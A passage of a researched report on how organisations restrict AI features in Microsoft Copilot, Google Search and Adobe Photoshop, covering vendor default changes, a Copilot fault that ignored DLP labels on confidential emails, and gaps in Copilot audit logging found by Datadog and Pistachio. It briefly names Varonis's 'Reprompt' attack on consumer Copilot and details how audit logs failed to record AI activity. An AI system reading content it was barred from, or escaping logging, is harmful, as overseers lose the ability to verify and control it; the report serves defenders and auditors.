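A default for unconfigured features helps only when the vendor lists a new capability as a new feature. A Microsoft customer with such a default would still have lost its restriction on Researcher and Analyst, because it had already configured the setting that Microsoft redefined. The default also doesn't extend a policy to the surfaces that GitHub's coverage table leaves blank.

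GitHub also warns of "policy drift", changes that accumulate because too many people inside a company can edit the settings. It recommends reviewing who has that access and watching the audit log for changes. This is sound advice against careless colleagues, but it probably does nothing about changes by the vendor, because the log has no edit to record when a setting's meaning changes and its value stays the same.

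### Policies that looked empty

Copilot Vision lets Copilot see a user's screen or camera view. Microsoft started to roll it out in June 2026, on by default for everyone with a premium Copilot licence. At first, administrators could allow it only for all users or for none. Microsoft later added an option to allow it for selected groups.

In Topedia Blog's *Restricting Vision in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the systems engineer Tobias Asböck reports that when an administrator uses these options, the console writes two values, one for the screen and one for the camera, into the cloud policies that companies use to manage Microsoft's Office apps. The values don't appear in the policy editor. Asböck found them in the data that the page loaded in the background, and suspects that Microsoft forgot to publish them.

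When Asböck restricted Vision to selected groups, the system created two policies, both named "Copilot Group configuration". Each showed zero configured settings when he opened it. An administrator clearing out old policies could easily delete these two, since they look empty and nobody remembers making them. Asböck found that deleting them resets Vision to its default, which is on for everyone. Renaming them made the system create both again, which risked conflicts between the copies.

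The stored values also seemed to be reversed. Each setting is a block, so 1 means the feature is off and 0 means it is on, but the group policies contained a 1 for the selected groups. If the haulage company tried to allow screen sharing only for its two programmers, they would lose it, and the payroll clerk would presumably keep it by default. Asböck advises administrators not to use the group option for now.

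This is one engineer's reading of the stored values, and he doesn't describe testing what people inside and outside the groups could do. Microsoft may also have corrected the problem since, but other administrators can check his findings because Microsoft's audit log has included changes to cloud policies since December 2024. The log attributes the two policies to the account that saved the Vision setting, so an auditor might ask an administrator about two empty policies that the administrator doesn't remember creating.

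### Los Angeles blocks Google's summaries

Some organisations have wanted to turn off an AI feature when the vendor offered no setting for it. In September 2026, the Los Angeles Unified School District, with half a million students, announced a one-year moratorium on student use of generative AI. It had already disabled AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google Search, on students' devices. But ordinary Google searches still produced AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with many results. The Next Web reported that Google had no switch to disable the AI features and keep Search.

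Parents raised the issue at a meeting of the school board's AI committee on Friday 13 November, and by Monday the summaries had disappeared from school devices. Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* that the district made no formal announcement. The campaign group Schools Beyond Screens LA found out what had happened by asking parents for videos of their children's laptop screens, then contacted the district, which confirmed the block. Officials confirmed it publicly that Wednesday, according to KFI AM 640's *LAUSD Disables Google AI Overviews, Reviews Google Search* (2026).

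The district hasn't explained how it blocked AI Overviews. It said it continually evaluates its safeguards, including third-party tools, and the Associated Press inferred that it had "likely" used one. Bonggolto (2026) states as fact in *LAUSD blocks Google AI Overviews for students over privacy and accuracy concerns* that the district used a third-party filter. Fairfax County's schools in Virginia reportedly built browser plug-ins to do the same.

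A filter of this kind has to detect the summary within a page that Google designs, so a change to the page could bring the summaries back without warning. It also works only on devices where the district can install it.

Google maintains that it can't remove AI from Search. "Search and AI are deeply integrated," Chris Phillips, its vice president for education, told The New York Times. The Los Angeles block shows that a school can hide the AI summaries and still use the search results. Phillips may have meant that Search can't run without AI behind it, which the block doesn't disprove, but most of the parents' complaints are about answers that students can see and copy. Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools turn off the AI features and keep Search.

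On 3 November, Google announced that Search, Gemini and related products would be "entirely off" for school students until administrators turned them on, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*. This improves the default, but from next year a school that restricts the AI tools will also lose Search, according to McNeal (2026) in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*. Jack Kelanic, the Los Angeles district's chief information officer, said the district could change its default search engine "literally overnight". A customer that size may gain more from threatening to leave than from any setting, but a single small school has much less leverage.

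### The New York Times bars a version of Photoshop

The New York Times forbids generative AI in news photographs. Its freelance photographers presumably edit on their own computers, so the paper cannot enforce the rule through an administrator setting. In November 2026 it emailed them to say they should not use Adobe's Photoshop 2027 on its assignments for now. According to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), the email warned that the new version uses AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users", and that this can leave a label in the file identifying the photograph as AI-generated. A spokesperson for the paper confirmed the rule to The Verge. Adobe had not answered The Verge's questions by 24 November.

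The email didn't name a feature. Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins*, uses Photoshop's Remove tool, which erases unwanted objects, to show how a photographer could break the rule unknowingly. The tool can run with generative AI, without it, or in an automatic mode that decides for each area of the picture. A photographer who leaves it on automatic can use generative AI without choosing to. But the tool has worked that way since October 2024, and the paper still allows the 2026 version of Photoshop, so the tool's behavior alone can't explain why the ban starts where it does.

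Adobe's apps write a label into the file whenever someone uses what Adobe calls a qualifying generative tool, and users can't turn this off. Brinsa edited a picture with one such tool, Generative Fill, after setting both of Photoshop's preferences for these labels to "None". Every JPEG, PNG and WebP file he exported still contained the label. Only BMP exports lacked it, because that old format has nowhere to store it. Photoshop warned him only at export, after he had made the edit.

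Brinsa thinks the ban was the right decision, because a photographer on deadline can check a version number in seconds but can't easily tell which tools are generative. That seems right, but photographers also give up every harmless improvement in the new version, and the old one doesn't entirely avoid the problem. In November a professional photographer complained on Adobe's forum that Instagram had labelled clients' pictures as AI-generated, although they came straight from camera files and went through Photoshop 2026. Nobody has pointed to a mislabelled photograph in the Times, so the ban was a precaution.

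### Why vendors switch features on

GitHub enables features by default so that users get the latest ones without waiting for an administrator. A useful tool can otherwise stay off for months because busy administrators haven't looked at it. Google argues that Gemini in Classroom bases its help on the teacher's own materials and that administrators can turn it off at any time. Adobe instead ties its labels to transparency laws in California and the European Union. If anyone could remove a label by changing a preference, it would do little to help readers tell whether a picture is real.

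Microsoft said that it acted on customer feedback and wanted people to have uninterrupted access to Researcher and Analyst, which it now counts as part of Copilot's core. This reasoning has some merit, since an administrator who disabled agents may have been worried about those built by staff or other companies, and may not have meant to remove two of Microsoft's own. Others will have meant to disable all agents, and Microsoft couldn't tell from the stored value which of these an administrator had intended.

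Vendors sometimes release a feature turned off. Jiang (2026), in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*, notes that Microsoft's Copilot is off by default for school pupils. Those aged 13 or over can use it only if an administrator enables it, and younger pupils can't use it at all.

Microsoft also made some features of Teams, its video meeting software, easier to switch off in July 2026, according to *Microsoft Teams just made it easier to shut down Copilot* (Endicott, 2026). A meeting's organiser can now turn off Copilot, the Facilitator agent and Intelligent Recap, which summarises the meeting afterwards. This is useful for a manager about to discuss redundancies, for example. However, the control belongs to organisers rather than administrators, so it depends on each organiser remembering to use it, and the organiser needs a licence.

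Two months later, Microsoft let administrators disable Copilot Chat entirely. Its activation by default had reached the Swiss Parliament earlier in the year, according to *Disabling Copilot Chat and Work IQ Chat* (Asböck, 2026). The new control works, but Asböck saw error messages in places where, he thinks, Microsoft had forgotten that it had built Copilot in. In organisations that haven't moved to Microsoft's newer system for managing apps, Copilot Chat still appears in Teams, although nobody can use it.

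Microsoft also added a narrower option that removes most of the chat's access to company data but leaves Copilot running in Word, Excel and meetings. An administrator who picks it to keep Copilot away from payroll spreadsheets would restrict the chat, but employees who open those spreadsheets could still use Copilot on them in Excel.

### When is an announcement enough?

Google published its plan for Gemini in Classroom in June 2026, two months before the change, and says this gave schools time to prepare. Its detailed notice to administrators came six days before the rollout, while schools were getting ready for the new school year. The principal of a high school in Ohio told Jiang he learned of the change from a news story. Torney recounts in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that several administrators told The New York Times they found out only after the change.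 Torney, who assesses AI products at the Youth AI Safety Institute, objects that Google leaves it to IT administrators to notice such changes.

How much this matters depends on what happens to an organisation that misses the announcement. If a vendor adds a feature but leaves it off, a customer who misses the notice may just start using it later. If the vendor turns the feature on but still honours existing refusals, as in Classroom, the risk falls on customers who had left a setting open, perhaps because it did little at the time. They need enough notice to reconsider, and six days is short for a school district that has to consult teachers and parents. Gmail users had no advance notice because the rollout began when it was announced.

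A notice has to do much more when the vendor weakens a restriction that customers have already set. It has to reach whoever is responsible for that restriction, identify the saved value that will change, and name a replacement that restores the old effect. Microsoft did the last two well in MC1185442, and a month was probably enough time for an administrator who read it. But the control panel, where the next person will look, still didn't show the gap. The hidden Vision policies were worse, because an administrator who opened them saw that nothing was configured. Retesting settings after each update can catch both kinds of change if the test covers every route to the feature, including the chat's tools.

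Microsoft could have converted each tenant's "No users" setting into a block on Researcher and Analyst in the Agent inventory, where blocks still worked. Administrators who never read Microsoft's notice would then have kept the restriction they had chosen, and those who wanted the two agents could have removed the block.

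## What happens when the software ignores a restriction that is set correctly?

An administrator who read Microsoft's notice about Researcher and Analyst had a month to restore the old restriction. A software fault comes with no notice, because the vendor may not know about it at first either. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential, although customers had set up DLP policies to keep such emails out of its answers. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324.

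Suppose the haulage company has a policy that excludes anything labelled "Confidential" from Copilot. The payroll clerk emails the director about five drivers who may lose their jobs, and labels the email "Confidential". A copy stays in the clerk's Sent Items folder. When the clerk later asks Copilot Chat which questions are still open with the director, the answer should leave out the five drivers, but under this fault it could include them, even though the label and the policy are both correct and the clerk has done nothing unusual.

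The fault affected only the Sent Items and Drafts folders, so the copy in the director's inbox apparently stayed blocked. However, TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could read entire threads in the two folders. Replies often quote the message they answer, so Copilot may also have read some text that other people had written.

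### A quick repair and a slow rollout

Customers first reported the problem on 21 January 2026, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports, from a log of Microsoft's alerts, that Microsoft identified a "code issue" and began deploying a patch within three hours of first logging the problem. About a week later, while the fix was still spreading through its servers, Microsoft dated the issue back to 21 January.

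The news site BleepingComputer reported the fault two weeks after the advisory. On 18 February, Microsoft said it was contacting some of the affected users, and by the next day some had confirmed that the fix worked. As of 20 February, the fix had reached most affected environments, according to TechInformed. Microsoft had scheduled another update for 24 February and expected to finish by then.

The advisory came 13 days after the first reports, and the rollout then took at least 17 more. A faster repair would have made almost no difference. Customers would have gained more if Microsoft had confirmed the reports sooner or warned them clearly enough that they could tell staff to avoid Copilot Chat in the meantime.

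Microsoft's first alert said Copilot Chat was "improperly summarizing email messages", which readers could mistake for a complaint about bad summaries. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* quotes Microsoft more plainly acknowledging that the emails had a sensitivity label and that "a DLP policy is configured". The Stack suggests that the alert's mild wording helped keep the fault out of view until BleepingComputer reported it. Even Tony Redmond, who leads the team behind a long-running reference book on Microsoft 365, learned from a reader's comment that the fault had affected his own tenant. By the time he tested Copilot with a labelled email of his own, the fix had arrived and Copilot withheld the contents.

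### What caused it, and how far did it reach?

Microsoft attributed the fault to a code issue that let Copilot pick up items in the two folders despite their labels. It later called the fix a "configuration update". Both descriptions can be true, since engineers can sometimes disable faulty code by changing a server setting. Neither description explains which check failed or why it apparently failed only in those two folders.

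On 19 February, while the fix was still rolling out, Microsoft explained why its label rule had covered only files in SharePoint and OneDrive. A component called AugLoop looked up each file's label through its SharePoint or OneDrive address, which a spreadsheet saved only on a laptop doesn't have. An administrator can work out from this explanation which other files the rule would miss. The description of CW1226324 doesn't include enough detail to do the same.

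TechInformed reports that the public copies of Microsoft's incident feed omit when the defect entered the software, how many tenants it affected and how many emails Copilot processed. The Stack could not establish whether the date of 21 January refers to the first complaints or to an update that broke the policy.

The number of emails involved depends heavily on when the fault began. Microsoft extended its Copilot policies to email during 2025 and, in a revised notice, expected to finish the general release in late September. If the fault existed from the start, it could have gone unreported for about four months. If an update in January caused it, the exposure before the first reports may have lasted only hours or days. Redmond called for a post-incident report to settle whether the fault had always existed. He also wondered how Microsoft tests its software, because confidential messages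 routinely end up in Sent Items and that folder seems easy to check.

The Stack asked Microsoft whether Copilot had sent any data outside the affected organisations, or across boundaries within them, and got no answer. Microsoft contacted affected customers to confirm that the patch worked. A customer that wanted a list of the emails Copilot had summarised would have had to reconstruct it from its audit log, if the log had recorded them.

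### A label does less than a label with a policy

Some press coverage confused this fault with limits that Microsoft documents. CX Today's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* quoted Microsoft's documentation that labelled content "remains available to Microsoft 365 Copilot for other scenarios", such as Teams and Copilot Chat. Petri went further and concluded that inconsistent treatment of labels was "exactly what allowed this bug to surface". If that were right, customers would have relied on protection that Microsoft never promised.

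But the quoted sentence concerns a different control. Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways*, also by Redmond, discusses an earlier version of that sentence, which describes labels with a blocking setting called BlockContentAnalysisServices. The setting stops Office programs from sending a file's content to Microsoft's online services for analysis, and so keeps the content from the Copilot features in those programs. Administrators can turn it on only with PowerShell commands. The setting does not appear on the web page where they create labels, as Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) notes.

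The setting's limits were public by June 2024, when a customer asked Microsoft whether Copilot in Teams could still reach a document with this block and an employee replied that the supported applications were Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook. In Redmond's own tests, the block worked better than the documentation suggested. Copilot Chat could find the documents and list their titles but could not summarise them. Microsoft has since widened the setting to cover every connected service that analyses content in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and its *Use sensitivity labels to block all connected experiences that analyze content* (2026) listed the change as launched by October. The setting still applies only to files in those three programs, so it would not have stopped Copilot Chat from accessing the clerk's email.

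A label can also restrict Copilot through encryption. According to Microsoft, encrypted content comes with usage rights, and Copilot can summarise it only for a user who has the right to copy text, known as EXTRACT. A user who may view an item but not copy from it gets a link instead of a summary. When an administrator sets up an encrypting label, the permission level that Microsoft preselects includes EXTRACT, so Copilot can still summarise the content for users given that level. For emails, "Do Not Forward" withholds EXTRACT and "Encrypt-Only" grants it.

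The person who encrypts something always keeps the right to copy from it, so Copilot can return people's own encrypted writing to them unless something else prevents it. Sent Items and Drafts hold people's own writing, so ordinary encryption would probably not have protected the clerk's email from the fault, leaving the DLP policy as its only protection.

That policy should have excluded the email. Microsoft documents that when a policy matches an item's label, the item's content "isn't used in the response or accessed by Copilot". The rule applies to Copilot Chat. Microsoft's advisory listed drafts as part of the fault, although the rule covers emails by the date they were sent and so could be read as leaving drafts out. CW1226324 was therefore an enforcement failure, while the limit that CX Today quoted was a scope gap in another setting.

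A software fault and a documented limitation can look the same to a user. For example, Microsoft states that a DLP policy cannot stop Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions inside a Teams channel, from summarising labelled files. If the haulage company kept its payroll spreadsheet among a channel's files, Channel Agent could summarise it even if all the software was working as documented. Waiting for a fix would not help, so the company would have to turn off Channel Agent or move the file.

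A policy that is slow to take effect can also look faulty. *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* (Redmond, September 2026) describes tests of new policies, including one to stop Copilot from using external email. The policies took far longer to start working than the four hours Microsoft gives for a changed policy to reach Copilot. If a policy still isn't working the morning after an administrator saves it, there may be a bug, or the administrator may only need to wait.

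### Did anyone see what they shouldn't have?

Microsoft told reporters that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", as ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* and other outlets reported. Nothing in the published accounts contradicts this. The person using Copilot had written the emails that it summarised.

If the reply is accurate, CW1226324 was less serious than Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that the security company Varonis described in January 2026. A single click could expose a victim's data to the attacker. Microsoft patched Reprompt that month. CW1226324 occurred without an attacker, and the summary went to the person who had written the email.

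But the reply doesn't help in judging whether the DLP policy worked. Permissions already keep Copilot away from anything the user can't open, so the policy only affects items the user can open. The reply would still have been true if Microsoft's software had ignored the policy in every folder, for every customer, since launch. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls the reply "technically true" but beside the point, because the policies did not authorise the AI to process the emails. Microsoft's documentation supports that reading. In its example, a made-up firm wants to keep data covered by the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, out of Copilot's summaries, and no employee opens someone else's files.

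An organisation can have good reasons to care about this even when only the author reads the summary. The author might pass on confidential text by mistake. The clerk, for example, might ask Copilot for a note on staffing and paste it into a message to the depot managers without noticing the sentence about the five drivers. A law firm may have promised a client that no AI system would process the client's papers, and a summary would break that promise even if only the client's own lawyer read it. Some institutions object to the processing itself. CX Today mentions that the European Parliament's IT department had reportedly just blocked built-in AI features on staff devices because it was concerned that AI tools could upload confidential correspondence to the cloud.

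The fault probably did little harm to a company that set up the policy only to stop colleagues from reading each other's mail. File and mailbox permissions would have been the right control for that. Redmond sees a case for treating drafts as less serious, since their authors haven't shared them with anyone, but he still thinks Copilot should have obeyed the policy.

Microsoft also said that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". This is accurate in the sense that customers' rules were still saved with the same values, which is also why the fault was silent. Microsoft may instead have meant that its other protections kept working. In either case, Copilot ignored the policy that applied to it, and Microsoft conceded later in the same statement that the behaviour "did not meet our intended Copilot experience".

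Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at Amazon's cloud business, told The Stack that "your security is only as strong as the provider's latest code push". The remark also applies to Amazon, which competes with Microsoft. Redmond drew a milder lesson, that labels and DLP policies are sound tools that a bug had stopped from working. He advises every organisation with Copilot to use them, along with a feature that hides whole SharePoint sites from Copilot but doesn't cover email.

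An organisation with a few items that no AI may ever process can use Double Key Encryption, which doesn't depend on Copilot skipping them. The customer holds one of the two keys needed to read the data, and Microsoft says Copilot cannot access it. A fault in how Copilot handles labels should not expose such a file, because Copilot would get only unreadable text. Microsoft intends this encryption for the most sensitive data, and users can't use Copilot in an Office program while such a file is open there, so few companies would want it for everyday mail.

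### Copilot Chat in Outlook after administrators blocked it

Microsoft's *Classic Outlook Copilot Chat appears available for GCC-M users* (2025) describes an earlier fault with a feature switch in GCC-M, a version of Microsoft's cloud for US government bodies. Copilot Chat still appeared in the left-hand bar of the classic Outlook program for Windows after administrators had removed users' Copilot licences or blocked the Copilot app. The page, last updated on 3 July 2025, marked the issue as fixed. Updated versions of Outlook were due on 8 July, and Microsoft expected to complete a matching change on its servers by 11 July.

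The page doesn't make clear how much these users could do. Microsoft acknowledged showing Copilot Chat to people "who should not have seen the experience", and said they might get error messages if their organisation had also disallowed web search. The separate policy on web search kept working. That suggests Copilot Chat may have answered questions where web search was allowed, but Microsoft doesn't say so, and it doesn't mention any exposure of data.

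This fault was much easier to notice than CW1226324. Everyone who opens Outlook can see an unwanted icon, including the administrator who thought it was gone. With the confidential emails, many users would have been pleased with a good summary. To notice the fault, someone had to recognise a detail in an answer, remember that it came from a labelled message, and know that a policy should have excluded that message.

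### Did Copilot ignore a ban on agents?

Digital Watch's *Copilot policy flaw allows unauthorized access to AI agents* reported that Microsoft's software was ignoring the "NoUsersCanAccessAgent" policy. Users could reportedly still install some agents, including ExpenseTrackerBot and HRQueryAgent, and administrators had to disable each agent separately. This would be a serious enforcement failure if true, but the report names no administrator or organisation that saw it happen and includes no confirmation from Microsoft, so it does not establish that the fault existed.

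There are also better-supported reasons why an agent might appear after an administrator has chosen "No users". In *We thought agents were off. Licensing proved us wrong*, a practitioner reports that the setting hid the tool for building agents in Teams and the Copilot app, but users might still be able to build them in Copilot Studio, a separate Microsoft product, because the Copilot licence included it and the setting didn't change the licence. The practitioner writes that this "is not a bug". According to Microsoft's *Manage SharePoint agents in Copilot Control System*, blocking a SharePoint agent affected only Copilot Chat, so the agent remained available in SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams. A third reason is the exemption for Researcher and Analyst.

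An administrator who met any of these could easily have reported that Copilot was ignoring the policy. The distinction matters because the customer can remedy each of them without waiting for Microsoft. The practitioner's team, for instance, wrote a daily script that compares the services in its licences with an approved list and turns off any that Microsoft has added. Such a script would not have caught CW1226324, because that fault changed nothing in the customer's licences.

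## Can audit logs show whether a restriction worked?

The fault with confidential emails could have shown up in the audit log. If Copilot summarised the payroll clerk's email about the five drivers, a complete log would contain an entry showing that Copilot had read an item labelled "Confidential" despite a policy forbidding it. An administrator who searched for such entries might have found the fault before Microsoft announced it. This search works only if the system logs every item Copilot reads and includes enough detail in each entry.

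### What an entry has to contain

Suppose the clerk asks about overtime and Copilot withholds the payroll spreadsheet. To prove later that the restriction worked, the haulage company needs a log entry that records the time, the user, the AI feature, the item, the rule that applied and the result. If the entry omits the feature, the company could mistake a refusal in Word for one in the phone app. It also needs the rule to tell whether the DLP policy stopped Copilot or the clerk had no permission to open the file.

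*Audit and Accountability (AU)*, a page from FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, reproduces a similar list from NIST's catalogue of security controls. An audit record must establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and the identity of the people or objects involved. The list doesn't include the rule that was applied, although a further provision lets an organisation require extra information. A log could therefore meet the basic requirement without showing which restriction blocked a file.

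Microsoft's Copilot log entries can hold all five facts, but they list a policy only when it blocked or restricted access. If Copilot reads a payroll file that it should have skipped, the entry looks much like one for any permitted file. The difference is in the file's label, which the entry stores as an ID code, so the administrator has to look up the code and check whether a policy covered that label on that day.

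The entry also leaves out the text of the conversation. *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) points out that Microsoft's documented fields only identify each prompt and response, and that administrators get the text by a separate route. If a manager has retyped ten salaries into an unlabelled email, the log will show only that Copilot read an unlabelled email.

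### Why a search can come back empty

If an administrator blocks Copilot from reading payroll files and then searches the audit log for successful reads, an empty result could mean that the block worked or that Copilot read the files and the system didn't record it. A broken log can therefore make a restriction look more effective than it is. Someone would eventually question an empty log for a feature that staff are supposed to use, but administrators expect an empty log after a block, so they have little reason to investigate. Claude Cowork's early absence from Anthropic's records was ambiguous in the same way.

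Auditing may be off. Microsoft turns it on by default for larger organisations, but Bertram notes that small-business licences, including Business Premium, are an exception. The haulage company may have one of these licences. Its administrator can check whether auditing is on with a single PowerShell command, but has to run it in the right PowerShell environment, because the same command always returns "False" in another of Microsoft's environments.

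An administrator may also search the log too early or too late to find an entry. According to Microsoft's *Search the audit log*, entries for core services such as email and file storage typically appear 60 to 90 minutes after an event, but Microsoft does not guarantee a time. Microsoft keeps entries for 180 days under most licences, and keeps some of them for a year under the most expensive ones.

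Even when the entry exists, a search can miss it. A search by operation name returns no results if the name is misspelt. The keyword box covers only the fields that all audit entries share, so typing the payroll file's name may not find a Copilot entry that lists the file among its details. An administrator responsible for one department sees only the entries for that department's users. Practical 365 warned in an older article that the same search could give different results in different Microsoft tools, apparently because of bugs or limits in one of them.

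NIST's catalogue also requires an alert when the logging process fails. That should catch a crashed logging service or a full disk. It would probably not catch software that runs normally but never writes one kind of entry. To find such a gap, someone has to perform an action and then look for its entry.

### Datadog compares the log with Microsoft's list

Researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, examined the audit log of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. During other research, they had noticed that some changes to an agent's settings did not appear in the log. Microsoft publishes a list of the Copilot Studio events it records and states that this recording is on by default in every tenant, so the researchers could check the log against specific claims.

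In *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026), researchers created a new agent and then made several changes that should each have produced a log entry. They edited its authentication settings, which determine how users sign in, and its settings for App Insights, a separate service that can record an agent's conversations. They also shared the agent with other users and published it. After 30 minutes, the only entries related to Copilot Studio were for the agent's creation and for general calls to the service. The researchers waited 24 hours in case the rest were late, then compared the log with Microsoft's list and found that four kinds of event were still missing.

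The entry for the agent's creation makes the result more convincing. It rules out the usual innocent explanations for an empty search, which are that auditing was off, that the researchers were searching in the wrong place, or that Copilot Studio could not deliver entries to the log.

Datadog reported the gap on 2 September 2025. Microsoft reproduced it within two weeks and rated it "Important" on 23 September. Microsoft had fixed the logging by 5 October, and Datadog retested it that month and found all four events. But two of them were missing again in November.

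| Documented event | August 2025 | October 2025, after the fix | Retests from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication settings changed | Missing | Logged | Missing or logged only sometimes |
| App Insights settings changed | Missing | Logged | Missing or logged only sometimes |
| Agent shared | Missing | Logged | No new problem reported |
| Agent published | Missing | Logged | No new problem reported |

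In December, Microsoft told Datadog that it was developing another fix, due by 15 January 2026. On 16 January, Datadog found that one of the two events now appeared some of the time. Microsoft asked for more test data, and on 2 March it said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Both events still appeared unreliably in Datadog's tests when Knowles published the study on 10 March.

Microsoft and Datadog could both be right. An intermittent fault may depend on which server handles a request or how a tenant is set up, so engineers who repeat the steps elsewhere may not see it. But Microsoft had reproduced the original gap, and by December it had accepted the new reports enough to start another fix. Its failure to reproduce the problem in March is therefore weak evidence that it was gone.

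Another user's test suggests a possible explanation. In *Copilot Studio Auditing*, a February 2026 post on Microsoft's community forum, sachinajjaplar (2026) reported that after they changed an agent's authentication settings in a test tenant, the log recorded a change to the agent's icon. If the same thing happened in Datadog's tenant, a search for the authentication event would have found nothing even though the log contained an entry for the change. This is one unconfirmed report, and it wouldn't explain the missing App Insights entries.

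Inconsistent event names also cause a smaller problem. In Microsoft's current list, the App Insights event is named "BotAppInsightsUpdate", but Knowles gives a longer name that starts with "BotUpdateOperation". Since a search needs the exact name, an administrator who copies the wrong one will get no results, even if the event was logged.

Microsoft now lists 21 kinds of event for building and changing agents, and Datadog tested only some of them, so its study doesn't show how complete the log is overall. It also doesn't show when the gap began, because 29 August 2025 is only the date the researchers identified it. A company that wants to know who changed an agent in July 2025 may find no log entry. Knowles suggests looking for indirect traces, such as sign-ins to Copilot Studio, but these show who used the product, not which settings they changed.

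Microsoft said that a fifth event Datadog had reported was being logged as intended, and it edited its documentation to match. This is a fair way to correct a mistaken page, but a customer who had built an alert around the old description would have had to notice the edit.

### Entries that did not name the file

An audit log entry can also omit a fact that an investigator needs. In July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes used a file in an answer without naming it in the audit log. He noticed the problem while generating log entries to test a Pistachio feature. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, he argues that the fault could easily occur by chance, so many customers' logs were probably incomplete. He doesn't say how often it happened.

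No other entry would have supplied the missing information. When a user opens a file directly, the log records that they accessed it, but when Copilot reads the file for them, the log contains a Copilot entry instead. Korman thinks this is the right design, since the user didn't open the file. But if the Copilot entry doesn't name the payroll spreadsheet, someone investigating a wage leak can't expect to find the name elsewhere in the log.

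Korman reported the fault on 4 July, and Microsoft completed a fix on 17 August. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a test after the fix in which the entries listed the files that Copilot had reviewed. The fault may have existed long before Korman reported it. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury, who founded an AI start-up, told the Black Hat security conference in August 2024 about errors in the logging of Copilot's file access.

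The fix applied to new entries. If the software had not recorded a file's name in June, it probably could not add it in August, so a customer's older records could stay incomplete after the fix. Under the usual 180-day retention limit, the last entries from before the fix expired in February 2026. A company that exported those entries, perhaps for a lawsuit or an internal investigation, may still be relying on them.

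### Should Microsoft have told its customers?

On 14 August 2025, three days before the fix, Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the fault. It also declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Microsoft's first reason was that it issues CVEs when customers must act to stay protected, but this fix would reach Copilot automatically.

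Korman replied that this contradicted Microsoft's policy. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), the Microsoft Security Response Center had announced that Microsoft would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers needed to act. Microsoft then told him that it had rated the fault "important", not "critical", which was the first he had heard of a rating. Korman accepts that the decision followed the policy on this point but disagrees with the policy.

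His objection draws on the CVE programme's rules, which Microsoft had quoted in its announcement. The rules recommend a public entry if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if it "requires action or risk assessment" by someone other than the supplier. Customers had nothing to install, but they might well have had a risk to assess. A hospital that relied on the log to show who had seen patient records, for example, needed to know that some entries might lack a file name. Korman makes this argument about organisations covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

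In its 2024 announcement, Microsoft acknowledged that some customers wouldn't want to spend time on flaws they can do nothing about, and introduced a filter so that they could skip them. The filter should ease any reasonable worry Microsoft had about sending administrators such notices. Instead of issuing a CVE, Microsoft could also have posted a short notice in its Message Center saying that Copilot entries from before 17 August might be incomplete.

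Much of what is public about the dispute comes from Korman's side. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* lists his article as its only report and uses the word "reportedly" for Microsoft's decision. The argument for a notice depends less on how Microsoft treated Korman than on the fault itself, because customers couldn't tell from their own logs which file names were missing.

### What Microsoft now promises to record

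Microsoft now promises that auditing, once turned on, will automatically log each interaction with Copilot, including references to the files, sites and other resources Copilot used. That covers the detail missing in 2025. The documented fields can also identify the agent and its version, the AI model, and whether Copilot searched the web. For AI products from other companies, customers must turn on a separate service and pay based on the number of records.

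Microsoft's list of logged Copilot Studio events includes all four types that Datadog found missing. Logging requires users to have a Microsoft 365 licence, and it does not cover government tenants under FedRAMP or some of the channels people can use to talk to an agent. Conversations on those channels would leave no entry even if the software worked perfectly.

Microsoft also records what administrators do with agents, such as deploying or removing them. When Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) tested this in February, the log included only actions on agents built in Copilot Studio. Unless Microsoft has since extended the logging, an administrator who removes another kind of agent will have no log entry to show an auditor.

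Datadog's results are a good reason not to treat any of these lists as proof of what the log contains. A reply to sachinajjaplar's post recommends performing each administrative action separately and writing down the exact name it appears under in the log. Bertram suggests a similar check for conversations, in which a test user sends Copilot a harmless prompt with a unique marker and the administrator looks for the entry.

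For the payroll rule, the haulage company could make two harmless files, one with the "Payroll" label and one without, and ask Copilot about both. The log should show a successful read of the unlabelled file and a failed attempt to access the labelled one, with the policy's name in the entry for the failure. If only the successful read appears, the block may have worked without leaving a record, or Copilot may never have tried to open the labelled file.

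The company would need to repeat the check after Microsoft repairs or changes the logging, since two of Datadog's four events passed in October and failed in November. It should also keep the dated results. If an auditor asks in December about a leak in June, a test from December is weak evidence of whether the log was complete at the time of the leak.

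## What does an opt-out from AI training cover?

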